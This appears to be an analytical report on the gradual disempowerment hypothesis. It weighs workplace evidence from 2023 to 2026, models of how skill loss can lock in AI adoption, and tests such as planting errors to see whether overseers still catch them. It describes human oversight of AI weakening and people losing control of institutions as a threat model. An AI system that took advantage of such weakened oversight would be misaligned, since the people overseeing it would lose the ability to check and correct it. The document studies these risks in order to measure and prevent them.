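# Testing gradual disempowerment predictions against workplace evidence, 2023 to 2026

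## What gradual disempowerment predicts about early delegation

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces their labor and judgment in many small steps. Companies, governments and individuals hand over tasks because a machine does them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. In the better-known AI safety scenario, by contrast, AI systems seize control within a short time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave the idea its standard form in January 2025, and a position-paper version followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026 the subject had reached a general audience, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

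The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns the end of a long process, and the workplace is a likely place for that process to start. Since 2023, many people have used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for writing, programming, research and advice. If the hypothesis is right about how people lose influence, some of the mechanisms it describes should already be operating in workplaces.

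Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without a person checking the result. Ordinary diffusion is the spread of a technology that people keep using because it helps them, and would drop without much difficulty if it stopped helping. A ratchet is a process in which each step of delegation makes it harder to return to human work, so that use persists after its original advantage has gone. Suppose a translation agency moves its work to a language model, and the model's price then triples. If the agency goes back to human translators within a month or two, its use of the model was ordinary diffusion. It would be a ratchet if the agency kept paying for the model because its translators had left the trade, even though human translators would now be better value.

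### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states currently serve ordinary people tolerably well. The usual explanation is that people control them through votes and purchases. The paper adds a second explanation, which is that institutions also need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce it and pass it on. An institution that neglects the people it depends on works less well, even where no law or election forces it to serve them.

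David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud thinks competition between countries explains this better than moral enlightenment does, because nations that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies.

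AI that can supply both labor and judgment removes institutions' dependence on people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and represented. Formal controls may stay in place, but they lose the support that this dependence provided, which few people noticed. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people see the trouble coming, they may not be able to use one institution to repair another, for instance by passing laws that protect human jobs, because the pressures spill over. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence legislation and public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes let them grow further. This part of the argument is the hardest to check against workplace data because it concerns what firms do with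 economic power once they have it.

### From the economy to the workplace

The economic part of the paper contains four mechanisms that bear on workplaces.

One pressure to delegate is competition. As AI systems improve, they move from routine tasks to decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that keeps close human control of those decisions becomes slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. It then either cedes authority to AI or loses business, and its managers' preferences matter less and less.

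Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI labor to become too fast, too large in volume and too complex for people to oversee. A manager who can read ten reports a week carefully cannot read ten thousand. A second AI system could screen the reports, but that leaves open who would check the screening.

The paper also describes anticipatory disinvestment, which means cutting investment in human skills because AI is expected to do the work later. A firm can close its training program, or a student can avoid a profession, because of a forecast, years before any AI system does the job well. The resulting shortage of trained people can then help make the forecast come true, because AI looks better by comparison.

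Finally, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. Most people get their claim on what an economy produces by working, so a lower labor share reduces their economic weight. In Kulveit and colleagues' illustrative chart, wages rise at first and then collapse rather than declining smoothly, which is what one would expect if AI makes workers more productive until it can replace them.

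"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes several measures besides the labor share: AI's share of gross domestic product as a category separate from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. These would be useful to know but hard to measure. National accounts divide income between labor and capital, and they record what an AI system earns as its owner's income. The measure of corporate decisions depends on what counts as deciding, because a manager who approves a recommendation after ten seconds has formally made the choice. Unsupervised spending is perhaps the easiest to measure because payments leave records, though someone would still have to establish which payments a person had looked at.

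### Five predictions

Five predictions about early delegation follow from these mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues state some of them outright, and the others apply their argument on a smaller scale or add a cause that the paper does not discuss.

1. Competitive pressure. Firms delegate tasks, and later decisions, because their rivals do, and firms that hold back lose ground. The paper states this directly. Adoption alone is weak evidence for it, since a firm may automate simply because the tool saves money. The telling cases are those in which managers delegate further than they would like to.

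2. Weaker oversight. As the volume of AI work grows, a smaller part of it receives effective oversight, meaning checking that would catch and correct a wrong output, as opposed to approval as a formality. The paper states the cause in terms of speed, scale and complexity. That individual workers also check less because they have come to trust the tool, or because they are short of time, is an extension.

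3. Loss of skill and knowledge. Employers invest less in people, and unaided performance, which is how well a person or organization does a task when AI is not available, gets worse. The paper supports only the part about investment. Its wording on anticipatory disinvestment concerns human capital, the skills and education of individuals. The decay of skills through disuse is an extension, and so is the loss of institutional knowledge, which is what an organization knows how to do through its people and their experience, much of it unwritten.

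4. A smaller role for labor. The labor share falls as AI takes over work. The paper states this. Because it also allows for an early rise in wages, good pay figures in the first years count for little against it.

5. Growing difficulty of reversal. Each step of delegation makes the return to human work more costly. The paper's claim is about civilization as a whole, an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". Applying it to a single firm, hospital or programmer is an extension, to which formal models of lock-in give a more exact shape.

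The hypothesis extends naturally from human capital to institutional knowledge. A company that hires no juniors for ten years will eventually have nobody who remembers the reasons for its procedures. But evidence of such a loss would support a later reading of the hypothesis more than it would support what Kulveit and colleagues wrote, and the same is true of most evidence on deskilling.

The predictions also differ in how strongly they would support the theory if confirmed. Competition, lighter checking, some loss of skill and a lower labor share could all accompany a useful technology that people remain free to abandon. Calculators, for example, made many people worse at long division without much reducing their influence. The prediction that delegation will become harder to reverse links the early years most closely to the feared outcome, but the paper gives the least workplace detail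 on it.

### What early data can and cannot test

Kulveit and colleagues do not say when disempowerment would happen or how likely it is. The dates and odds in their discussion of related work come from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. They also leave open how far the labor share must fall, or how many corporate decisions must pass to AI, before the process becomes dangerous.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it sets no deadline and no minimum level of delegation. Data from 2023 to 2026 can still show whether the precursors exist and how strong they are. If firms that keep people in charge do as well as firms that do not, the competitive mechanism is weaker than the paper suggests. If companies take work back from AI without much trouble, there is less reason to think delegation is hard to reverse. The opposite findings would provide only limited support for the hypothesis,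 because ordinary diffusion of AI would produce some of them too.

Four years of workplace data can show that lost influence is getting harder to regain, but not that people have lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently subordinate civilization, sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence nor temporary delegation meets that standard.

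Researchers have only just begun to measure even the precursors of gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It focuses on what it calls situational disempowerment, which concerns individuals and includes how inaccurate their beliefs about reality are. The study found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. It also found that the potential for disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, for reasons that remain uncertain. These findings are useful evidence about people who rely on a chatbot for advice, but they are far from showing that companies and states will stop needing people.

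Early critics noticed the shortage of testable claims. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly sympathetic critique, argues that the paper is too abstract to assess. It asks for examples of activities that harm people but that competition would reward, and for an estimate of how strong the reward would be. Another early reader wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and proposed that the owners of capital would stay aware of what their AI systems did and could change course. A co-author of the paper replied that this is already not quite true, because shareholders know little about what their companies are doing and many chief executives do not understand most of what goes on in theirs. The co-author added that an executive who notices a harmful practice can shut down a department, but cannot so easily stop a practice that every competitor has adopted. The reply clarifies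 the mechanism but does not supply the missing data, and the critic kept asking for a simple scenario in which each step looked plausible.

The critique makes a more damaging point about labor. If human work loses its value, the income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of capital, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore argues that an extreme concentration of power among a few humans is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, unless AI systems themselves have goals that conflict with human interests. The difference might be slight for most workers, but a falling labor share is consistent with both outcomes, so on its own it can't show which one is happening.

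According to the same critique, people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with better information and with powerful AI to help them. If delegation is as easy to undo in ten years as it is now, waiting does little harm and is probably wise. But if it gets harder to undo with every year of use, people will be less able to act on the better information when they get it.

### The rival expectation

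The main alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because a new capability changes little until someone has built products on it, people have learned to use those products, and organizations and laws have adapted. Each of these stages can only happen so fast. Narayanan's World Bank slides give the example of factory electrification, which required changes to organizations and business models before it could spread. The slides also include early figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

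Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if AI capabilities advance quickly, because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion, since a feature can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight and still go unused. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The many steps between invention and effect give people many chances to intervene, and malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation already restrain careless use in medicine.

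The two accounts make opposite predictions about oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect human control to weaken as AI does more work. Narayanan and Kapoor, as the 2026 rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarizes them, expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They disagree less about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is fierce in fields such as law and scientific research, but think it mostly produces arms races there, in which everyone works faster and society gains little.

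Some of their commitments are also loose. They describe the core of their thesis as a weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and call it as much a prescription as a prediction. They acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they do give one dated expectation. When asked about 2027, they answered that the world would look pretty much as it did in 2025.

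In a later restatement of their position, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan separate two arguments that readers tend to confuse. Their view of the labor market depends on how fast AI diffuses, and their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson disagreed with them about the dangers but agreed about jobs, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment in occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

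Slow change in the labor market is evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is much weaker evidence against "Gradual Disempowerment," which predicts small steps and allows for a period of rising wages. The dispute over whether AI is a normal technology has mostly been about how fast delegation spreads. Whether people can take back what they delegate is a separate question, since delegation could spread slowly and still be irreversible.

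Normal technologies can also be hard to reverse. Once owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors, returning to steam would have been expensive. Electricity still does not meet the definition of a ratchet, because it never lost its advantage and nobody had a reason to go back. Similarly, continued use of language models alone does not show whether people keep using them because the tools still help or because people can no longer manage without them.

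## How skill loss can make AI adoption hard to reverse

Skill loss is one reason delegation to AI could become hard to reverse. In 2026 several researchers built mathematical models of how this could happen across a whole population of workers. Such models can show what would have to be true for workers to get stuck relying on AI, and which changes would let them stop, but not whether this has happened in any real workplace.

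### Payoffs and skill

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) model a large population of people who all do the same kind of task, such as writing text or code. At any moment, each person works either unaided or with AI, and the two options bring different rewards.

- Unaided work pays b_h × s. Here s is the person's skill, which is 1 for a full expert, and b_h is what a full expert earns.
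- AI-assisted work pays b_a − c × x. Here b_a is the benefit of AI to someone who is its only user, x is the share of the population using AI, and c is the strength of crowding.

Crowding lowers the value of AI-assisted work, such as stories or designs, because people with similar tools produce similar results. The payoff from using AI does not depend on the user's skill.

Skill rises with practice and falls with reliance on AI.

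- While a person works unaided, skill changes at the rate ε(1 − s), so it climbs toward 1.
- While a person uses AI, skill changes at the rate ε(η − s), so it sinks toward η.

The symbol η (eta) stands for the skill that a permanent AI user keeps, and ε (epsilon) sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. If η is zero, an expert who switches to AI has half their skill left after one half-life and a quarter after two. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research on unused cognitive skills that implies half-lives of weeks to months.

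People decide whether to use AI by copying others. From time to time, a person compares their earnings with those of someone picked at random, and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if it pays better. Copying does not transfer skill, so an AI user who imitates a well-paid expert starts unaided work with whatever skill they have left. A few people also switch at random, at a rate m.

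### When a population has two stable states

Suppose that a constant share x of the population uses AI for a long time. Average skill then settles at 1 − (1 − η)x. If unaided workers have roughly this average skill, AI-assisted work pays more than unaided work by

b_a − b_h + Γx, where Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c.

Γ (gamma) measures the balance between two effects of growing adoption. The term b_h(1 − η) is the pay that unaided work loses as skills fade, which makes AI more attractive. The term c is the pay that AI-assisted work loses through crowding, which makes AI less attractive. When Γ is positive, each new user makes AI more attractive to everyone else.

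Random switching pulls the population toward an even split between the two ways of working. Adoption holds steady when this pull exactly offsets imitation, which happens when

b_a = b_h − Γx + m(2x − 1) / [x(1 − x)].

A graph can show this, with adoption x on the horizontal axis and the benefit of AI on the vertical axis. If the curve always rises, each level of benefit corresponds to one level of adoption, so a tool gains users as it improves and loses them as it gets worse. If the curve rises, dips and rises again, some levels of benefit correspond to three levels of adoption. Adoption can settle at the lowest or the highest of these. The middle level is a tipping point, and adoption falls to the lowest level if it is slightly below that point and climbs to the highest if it is slightly above.

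The slope of the curve is −Γ + m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²]. The bracket is smallest when half the population uses AI, and there it equals 8. So the curve dips, and two stable states exist for some values of b_a, exactly when

Γ > 8m.

Skill loss therefore makes adoption hard to reverse only if it outweighs crowding by a margin that depends on how often people switch at random.

### A worked example

Frigerio and colleagues set b_h = 1, so an expert earns 1, and η = 0, so someone who uses AI indefinitely ends up with no skill. They also set c = 0.25 and m = 0.002. Γ is then 0.75, well above 8m = 0.016, so the condition holds. The curve turns where about 5% and about 95% of people use AI, at benefits of 0.925 and 0.325 respectively.

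If AI starts out poor and slowly improves, hardly anyone uses it until its benefit passes about 0.925, and then almost everyone switches. If AI then gets worse or more expensive, almost everyone keeps using it until the benefit drops below about 0.325, called the return threshold, and only then do they go back to working without it. This pattern is called hysteresis, which means that the present state depends on past history, so restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state.

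At a benefit of 0.6, two populations with the same tool can look completely different. The figures below follow from the equations above.

| Benefit of AI = 0.6 | Population that arrived from below | Population that arrived from above |
|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Average skill | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Payoff of AI-assisted work | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Payoff of unaided work at average skill | 0.99 | 0.01 |

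The population that arrived from above earns about a third as much as the other one. Yet using AI is still each member's best choice in the short run, because anyone who gave it up would earn next to nothing at first. This fits the definition of a ratchet. People keep using AI because few experts are left, even though it pays less than expert work.

### When unaided workers stay skilled

Unaided workers are the ones who practice, so they should be more skilled than the population as a whole. The derivation left out this difference. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people and tracked each person's skill separately, the gap between the two thresholds was much smaller.

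How much the gap shrinks depends on ρ (rho), the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people switch between the two ways of working. The skill-loss part of Γ must be divided by 1 + ρ. With ρ at about 1 and the other numbers unchanged, adoption jumps up when the benefit rises to 0.96 and comes back down when it falls to 0.79. A benefit of 0.6 is now below the return threshold, so a population that adopted AI when the benefit was higher would go back to unaided work. The large gap in the worked example appears only when people switch much faster than their skills change.

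The gap closes completely when ρ reaches about 2.76, which means people would have to stick with one way of working for about four skill half-lives, or eight months if the half-life is two months. Persistent habits weaken lock-in because a person who goes back to unaided work and stays there has time to relearn the skill, and then becomes worth imitating. But persistence also splits the population into highly skilled people and people who can do little without AI.

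### Relearning and forgetting

In the equations so far, people learn and forget at the same speed. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, lets these speeds differ in a closely related, independently developed model. He first leaves out crowding and random switching and sets an expert's earnings to 1. A population of experts then adopts AI when AI's benefit exceeds 1, however fast skills change.

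To find the return threshold, Lambiotte imagines a population in which everyone relies on AI and one person, a holdout, stops. The holdout begins with no skill and earns little, improves with practice, and may give up at any time. Other people notice how the holdout is doing, and some follow. Unaided work spreads, as a disease would, if the average holdout converts more than one other person before giving up. This happens when the holdout's average skill over the whole period of holding out is greater than the payoff of AI-assisted work.

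If earnings influence imitation only weakly, the return threshold is close to ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ depends on the speed of relearning. With the stronger influence Lambiotte uses, the threshold is 0.32 when skills return at a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider their choice, and 0.49 when relearning is twice as fast.

The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, because the skill is already gone by the time everyone relies on AI. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. Making skills fade four times as fast did not change the level of benefit below which the holdouts could draw the population back from relying on AI.

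Forgetting matters earlier, while adoption in a population could still rise or fall. At a benefit of 0.6, and with skills already adjusted to the level of adoption, the tipping point is 71% adoption when skills fade slowly and 48% when they fade four times as fast.

### Equal averages, opposite outcomes

Where a population ends up depends on who has the skill, not only on how many people use AI and the average skill level. Lambiotte compares populations in which 70% of people use AI, the average skill is 0.6, and the benefit of AI is again 0.6. Some return to unaided work, while in others everyone ends up using AI.

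Suppose all of the unaided workers and 43% of the AI users are experts. By the dividing line Lambiotte estimated from his simulations, this population goes back to unaided work. Now suppose 40% of the unaided workers and 69% of the AI users are experts. The average share of experts is the same, but this population ends up relying on AI entirely.

Unaided workers earn more when they are more skilled, so other people notice their skill and copy them. An AI user's skill has no effect on what they earn, and it fades unless they return to unaided work in time. Lambiotte calculates that a unit of skill held by an unaided worker has about three times as much influence on the outcome as a unit held by an AI user. A company could therefore employ many experts and still be close to losing their expertise, if most of them have stopped working without AI.

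### A temporary price cut

A period of cheap AI can have lasting effects in this model. Lambiotte starts with a population that mostly works unaided at a benefit of 0.6, with some random switching. He raises the benefit to 1.2, as low prices might, and later puts it back to 0.6.

Whether people keep relying on AI after low prices end depends on how long those prices last. If people reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, none of 20 simulated populations keeps relying on it after 15 weeks of low prices. After 16 weeks, 30% of them do, and after 17 weeks, all of them do. These populations were still relying on AI when the simulation ended, the equivalent of more than seven years later. The threshold is 37 weeks if skills fade more slowly and 11 weeks if they fade very fast.

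A tool that slows the loss of skill would therefore give people more time but leave the return threshold unchanged. Training or other help for people who are trying to go back would change the threshold.

The result is less robust than the sharp change between 15 and 17 weeks suggests. This simulation has no crowding. When Lambiotte adds a modest amount (c = 0.15) and keeps the other settings, two stable states exist only for benefits between 0.610 and 0.845. The original benefit of 0.6 is just below that range, so the population would eventually go back to unaided work once prices returned to normal.

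### Whether lock-in needs skill loss

In both models, hysteresis disappears if skills do not fade. Setting η = 1 in the equations of Frigerio and colleagues makes Γ equal to −c, which is never positive. In Lambiotte's version without crowding, people adopt AI when its benefit rises above 1 and drop it when the benefit falls below 1.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, state a more general result for financial markets. In their model, investment firms choose between AI and human judgment. AI systems tend to make the same errors, their predictions influence the prices they predict, and managers risk their careers by departing from what other managers do. The theorem covers models of this type in which the firms do not change over time, so human judgment stays as good as it was. Meng and Chen conclude that such models have no hysteresis, meaning that the market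 tips into AI and back at the same point. If human judgment deteriorates with disuse, the two tipping points differ.

Meng and Chen limit the claim to this class of models. They also note that skill loss is only one process that would make AI adoption hard to reverse. Reorganizing a firm around AI or losing institutional knowledge would have the same effect, because either makes the alternative to AI worse the longer the firm relies on AI.

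Even within its class, the theorem also requires that given circumstances always lead to the same outcome. Elsewhere in the paper, Meng and Chen find that pressure to conform can produce two stable levels of AI use without any loss of skill. If firms adjust gradually, a market at the high level would normally stay there when the pressure eases a little, which is itself hysteresis. Economists have long known of other causes of lock-in, such as the cost of replacing equipment. The theorem is best taken as showing that skill loss can create a ratchet where there would otherwise be none, and it does not rule out other causes.

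Automation can also persist without a ratchet such as skill loss. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model an organization that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lower cost after allowing for risk. They assume that AI's cost never rises, human costs stay the same, and switching between the two costs almost nothing. Under those assumptions, a task given to AI never returns to a human, a result they call the "Irreversibility of Automation".

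The name is misleading, because the organization could reverse its decision at any time. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI's cost falls from $120 to $60. The organization moves the task to AI once the cost drops below $100. If a price rise or a serious failure then pushes AI's cost to $110, the organization gives the task back to the person. It keeps using AI because AI keeps becoming better value, which is ordinary diffusion.

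At the other extreme, skill might not come back even after people stop using AI. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability of a worker or organization to handle unfamiliar problems. Rebuilding that ability takes mentors, established routines and some existing competence, so an hour of practice restores less when less of the ability remains. Below a certain level, the ability keeps declining even with no AI in use, and only direct retraining or a change in how people work can reverse the decline. Battu did not fit the model to data. In the paper's illustrative example, the threshold is about 5% of full capacity, so recovery fails only after nearly all of the ability is lost. If rebuilding from a low level is instead relatively easy, the ability recovers smoothly.

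### How well the assumptions hold up

Nobody has estimated these models from workplace data. The figures 0.925 and 0.325 illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any occupation. Several of the assumptions behind them also make lock-in a more likely result.

One assumption is that permanent AI users lose all of their skill. Studies have measured some loss among people who use AI at work, but total loss is an extreme case. In the worked example, there are no longer two stable states if AI users keep at least 73% of full skill. When ρ is 1, keeping about 47% is enough. A tool that leaves people part of the work could therefore remove the trap if it stops the decline at a high enough level, rather than just slowing it.

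Another assumption is that AI benefits a novice as much as an expert. In many jobs, expertise helps people ask for the right thing and notice when the answer is wrong, so a user whose skill fades also gets less out of the tool. Lambiotte tested this assumption in the version of the model with crowding and random switching. The range of benefits that produces two stable states is 0.24 wide when skill makes no difference to AI-assisted work. It narrows to 0.14 when full skill adds 0.2 to the AI payoff, and to 0.05 when it adds 0.4.

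People in these models also never plan ahead. They compare what others earn today and ignore what they could earn themselves after some practice. This matters a great deal in the worked example, where a worker in the population that relies on AI earns 0.35. Assuming a half-life of two months, the skill equation implies that a worker who gave up AI and practiced would be earning more than 0.35 after about five weeks. In less than three months, their total earnings since giving up AI would match what they would have earned by keeping it. For an employer, this is an ordinary training expense, and a company that could see the benefit would probably pay it.

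Lock-in is more plausible where relearning is slow. If relearning took ten times as long as forgetting, the same worker would need about a year to match the AI payoff and more than two years to make up the lost earnings. Few people could afford that without help, and a company under pressure from rivals might not wait either. The models therefore support lock-in more strongly for occupations that take years to learn than for tasks people can relearn in a month.

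More varied AI output could make AI adoption harder to reverse, because it would weaken crowding, one of the forces that push people back toward unaided work. Frigerio and colleagues find that lowering c from 0.25 to 0.10, with ρ at 1, hardly changes the benefit at which people adopt AI but reduces the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65. They do not conclude that AI output should be less diverse, since variety may be valuable for other reasons.

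Neither model includes the training of newcomers. Lambiotte mentions newcomers as one thing random switching could represent, but a person who switches at random keeps their existing skill, whereas a newcomer brings skill from outside. A fully trained newcomer who joined the population that relies on AI would earn 1 by working unaided, against 0.35 with AI, and would be worth copying from the first day. A steady supply of such people would make a return to unaided work easier. Anticipatory disinvestment would prevent this, because newcomers would arrive with little skill.

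## Observations that would tell a ratchet from ordinary diffusion

AI systems improved throughout 2023 to 2026, and people used them more. A ratchet would produce that pattern, because people who are losing the ability to work without AI keep using it, but so would ordinary diffusion, because people keep using a tool that is getting better. Economists call this an identification problem. Both explanations fit the usage data, so we could not tell them apart even with a perfect record of who used which model, and how often.

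A ratchet and ordinary diffusion would look different only where AI's advantage over human work shrinks or disappears. This can happen when a system fails at a task, its price rises, a regulator or employer bans it, or it goes offline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that assumption held everywhere, nobody would have an economic reason to go back to human work, and nobody would find out whether they could. The evidence therefore has to come from local setbacks, in a single firm or kind of task, while AI as a whole keeps improving.

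The setback also has to be the right size. In Lambiotte's model, the return threshold is 1 if skills never fade and about 0.32 if they do. A fall in AI's advantage from 1.2 to 1.1 should leave use unchanged in both cases, and a fall to 0.2 should end it in both. Only a fall to between 0.32 and 1 is informative. The relevant advantage is that of the best AI available. If one supplier triples its price and its customers move to another supplier's model, human work has gained nothing, and the episode provides little evidence about either hypothesis.

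### Six tests

| Test | If delegation is a ratchet | If it is ordinary diffusion | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does use fall back when AI's advantage falls? | Most users stay, even where human work is now better value | Most users leave once contracts and habits allow | Use before and after a price rise or failure, with the cost and quality of human work |
| 2. Does the cost of return grow with the length of delegation? | Long-term users need more time, money or outside help to go back | The cost is modest and much the same for everyone | Retraining time, hiring costs and lost output, for groups that started at different dates |
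| 3. Does unaided performance recover with practice, and how fast? | Slowly, partly or not at all | Within days or weeks | Repeated tests without AI: before adoption, after it, and during practice |
| 4. Do overseers catch planted errors less often over time? | Yes, and they still miss them when they try hard | Catch rates hold, or recover once people have a reason to look | Errors of known difficulty, slipped into normal work at intervals |
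| 5. Do firms that keep human control lose ground to rivals? | Yes, even where their work is as good and costs no more | Only where AI does the work better or more cheaply | Sales, profits and survival of similar firms with different rules on who decides |
| 6. Does the supply of trained people shrink? | Yes, and higher pay fails to restore it | Training shifts to other skills, and supply responds to pay | Trainee places, junior hires, departures of experienced staff, pay and unfilled vacancies |

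The tests of use, cost of return and recovery relate directly to the definition of a ratchet. The other tests cover conditions that could make a return expensive.

### Whether people go back

The first test depends on observing whether people choose to keep using AI after a price rise or a run of bad results. A ban or an outage removes that choice. Use drops to zero under either the ratchet or the diffusion explanation, and it will probably resume when access returns, since the tool is as good as before. Bans and outages are more useful for the second and third tests, because they show how much work people get done without AI, how good that work is, and whether it improves over the weeks. An outage of a few hours shows little about this, since people can wait for it to end.

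A slow response can look like a ratchet. A firm may keep paying for a tool it no longer values because the contract runs until December, or because nobody has compared the costs. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI use affects people's capacity to adapt, distinguishes slow adjustment from hysteresis.

Simulations by Lambiotte show how easily a ratchet could be confused with ordinary diffusion. He raised the benefit of AI steadily, held it there, and then lowered it at the same speed. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the slowest rise took the equivalent of 70 years. In that run, adoption rose past one half at a benefit of 0.86 and fell back below it at 0.45. When the rise took about two years, the figures were 1.11 and 0.19. Skills faded and returned at the same speeds in both runs, but the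 gap more than doubled because conditions changed faster than people responded. The years 2023 to 2026 are much closer to the fast case, so some continued use after a setback is weak evidence of a ratchet. A fair test would wait until contracts have run out and employers have had time to hire or retrain.

### What a return costs

The models of skill loss roughly predict the result of the second test. Suppose that skill has a half-life of two months, that people relearn as fast as they forget, and that permanent AI users eventually lose all of their skill. The table shows how long an expert would need to practice to get back to 90% of full skill.

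| Time spent relying on AI | Skill left | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 3.1 months |
| 2 months | 50% | 4.6 months |
| 6 months | 13% | 6.3 months |
| 12 months | 2% | 6.6 months |

The effect of delegating work to AI grows quickly and then levels off. A researcher who compared people after one year of AI use with people after three years would find almost no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the length of delegation does not matter. The comparison has to include people in their first weeks of use. Institutional knowledge probably fades more slowly, because it is lost as the people who hold it leave, which takes years.

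Early adopters also differ from late ones. They may have been worse at the task, or liked it less, before they used AI. An employer can avoid this problem by introducing a tool in one office at a time, in an order unrelated to anyone's skill.

Researchers need a series of tests to measure recovery, because a single test on the first day without AI shows how far performance has dropped but cannot distinguish a rusty skill from a lost one. Lambiotte notes that studies of earlier technologies often measured poorer learning or poorer performance during use, and more rarely the loss of skills people already had. He recommends measuring both.

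A useful experiment would compare people who only stop using AI with people who stop and also receive training. If only the trained group recovered, rustiness would be a poor explanation, and a point of no return like the one in Battu's model would look more plausible.

Regular practice without AI could supply much of this data. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends such practice for knowledge workers who use AI, modeled on the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The aim is to keep people competent, but an employer who kept the scores could also track unaided performance over time.

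Frigerio and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs only one round of measurement. In their model, once adoption has settled,

skill gap = Var(s) / [(1 − η) × x(1 − x)].

The skill gap is the average unaided skill of people who currently work unaided minus that of people who use AI. Var(s) is the variance of skill across everyone, x is the share using AI, and η is the share of full skill that a permanent AI user keeps. Suppose half of a profession uses AI, the gap is 0.4 and the variance is 0.06. Then 1 − η = 0.06 / (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.6, so permanent users would keep 40% of full skill.

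Even a gap that large does not necessarily mean lock-in. In the same model, the gap equals (1 − η) × ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the speed of skill change relative to the speed of switching, so ρ is 2 here. Lock-in requires (1 − η)/(1 + ρ) to exceed the strength of crowding by a small margin. That expression equals 0.2 in this example, below the 0.25 that Frigerio and colleagues assume for crowding. People in this profession would have lost a lot of skill but would still go back to unaided work if AI's benefit fell far enough, and the two thresholds would be the same.

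The shortcut attributes every difference in skill to past AI use. In a real profession, some people are better to begin with, which raises the variance. Weaker workers may also adopt AI sooner, which widens the gap. Test scores from before adoption would help correct for both.

### Planted errors and what they miss

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", argues that many proposed measures count how much people use AI, which does not show whether they have gained or lost power. If AI wrote all of everyone's code, programmers would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be pleased to see so much valuable work done. Krueger suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. He also lists some signs of disempowerment: people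 say they feel disempowered, become less able to predict what a system will do, or approve its decisions without examining them.

His point applies to lasting use as well as rising use. One reply to the post described musical instruments as deeply empowering technology. A pianist cannot perform without a piano, but few would say that pianos have disempowered pianists. So even clear proof of a ratchet would leave open whether people had lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include telling helpful augmentation from harmful displacement of human influence, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

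Some measures already go beyond counting use. *Who's in Charge?* grades reliance on a scale. At the low end, AI is one resource among many and the user manages normally without it. Further up, the user has difficulty functioning without AI and feels distress when it is unavailable. This scale is closer to what the hypothesis is about, but the grades come from what people write in conversations with an assistant, and someone who says they could not cope without it may be wrong.

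Krueger proposes sending overseers examples they should flag, to find out whether they are approving AI decisions without examining them. An insurer could slip 50 wrongly decided claims into its reviewers' work each quarter and count how many they flag. Because the insurer knows which claims are wrong, it can calculate a catch rate, which it cannot get from ordinary approval records.

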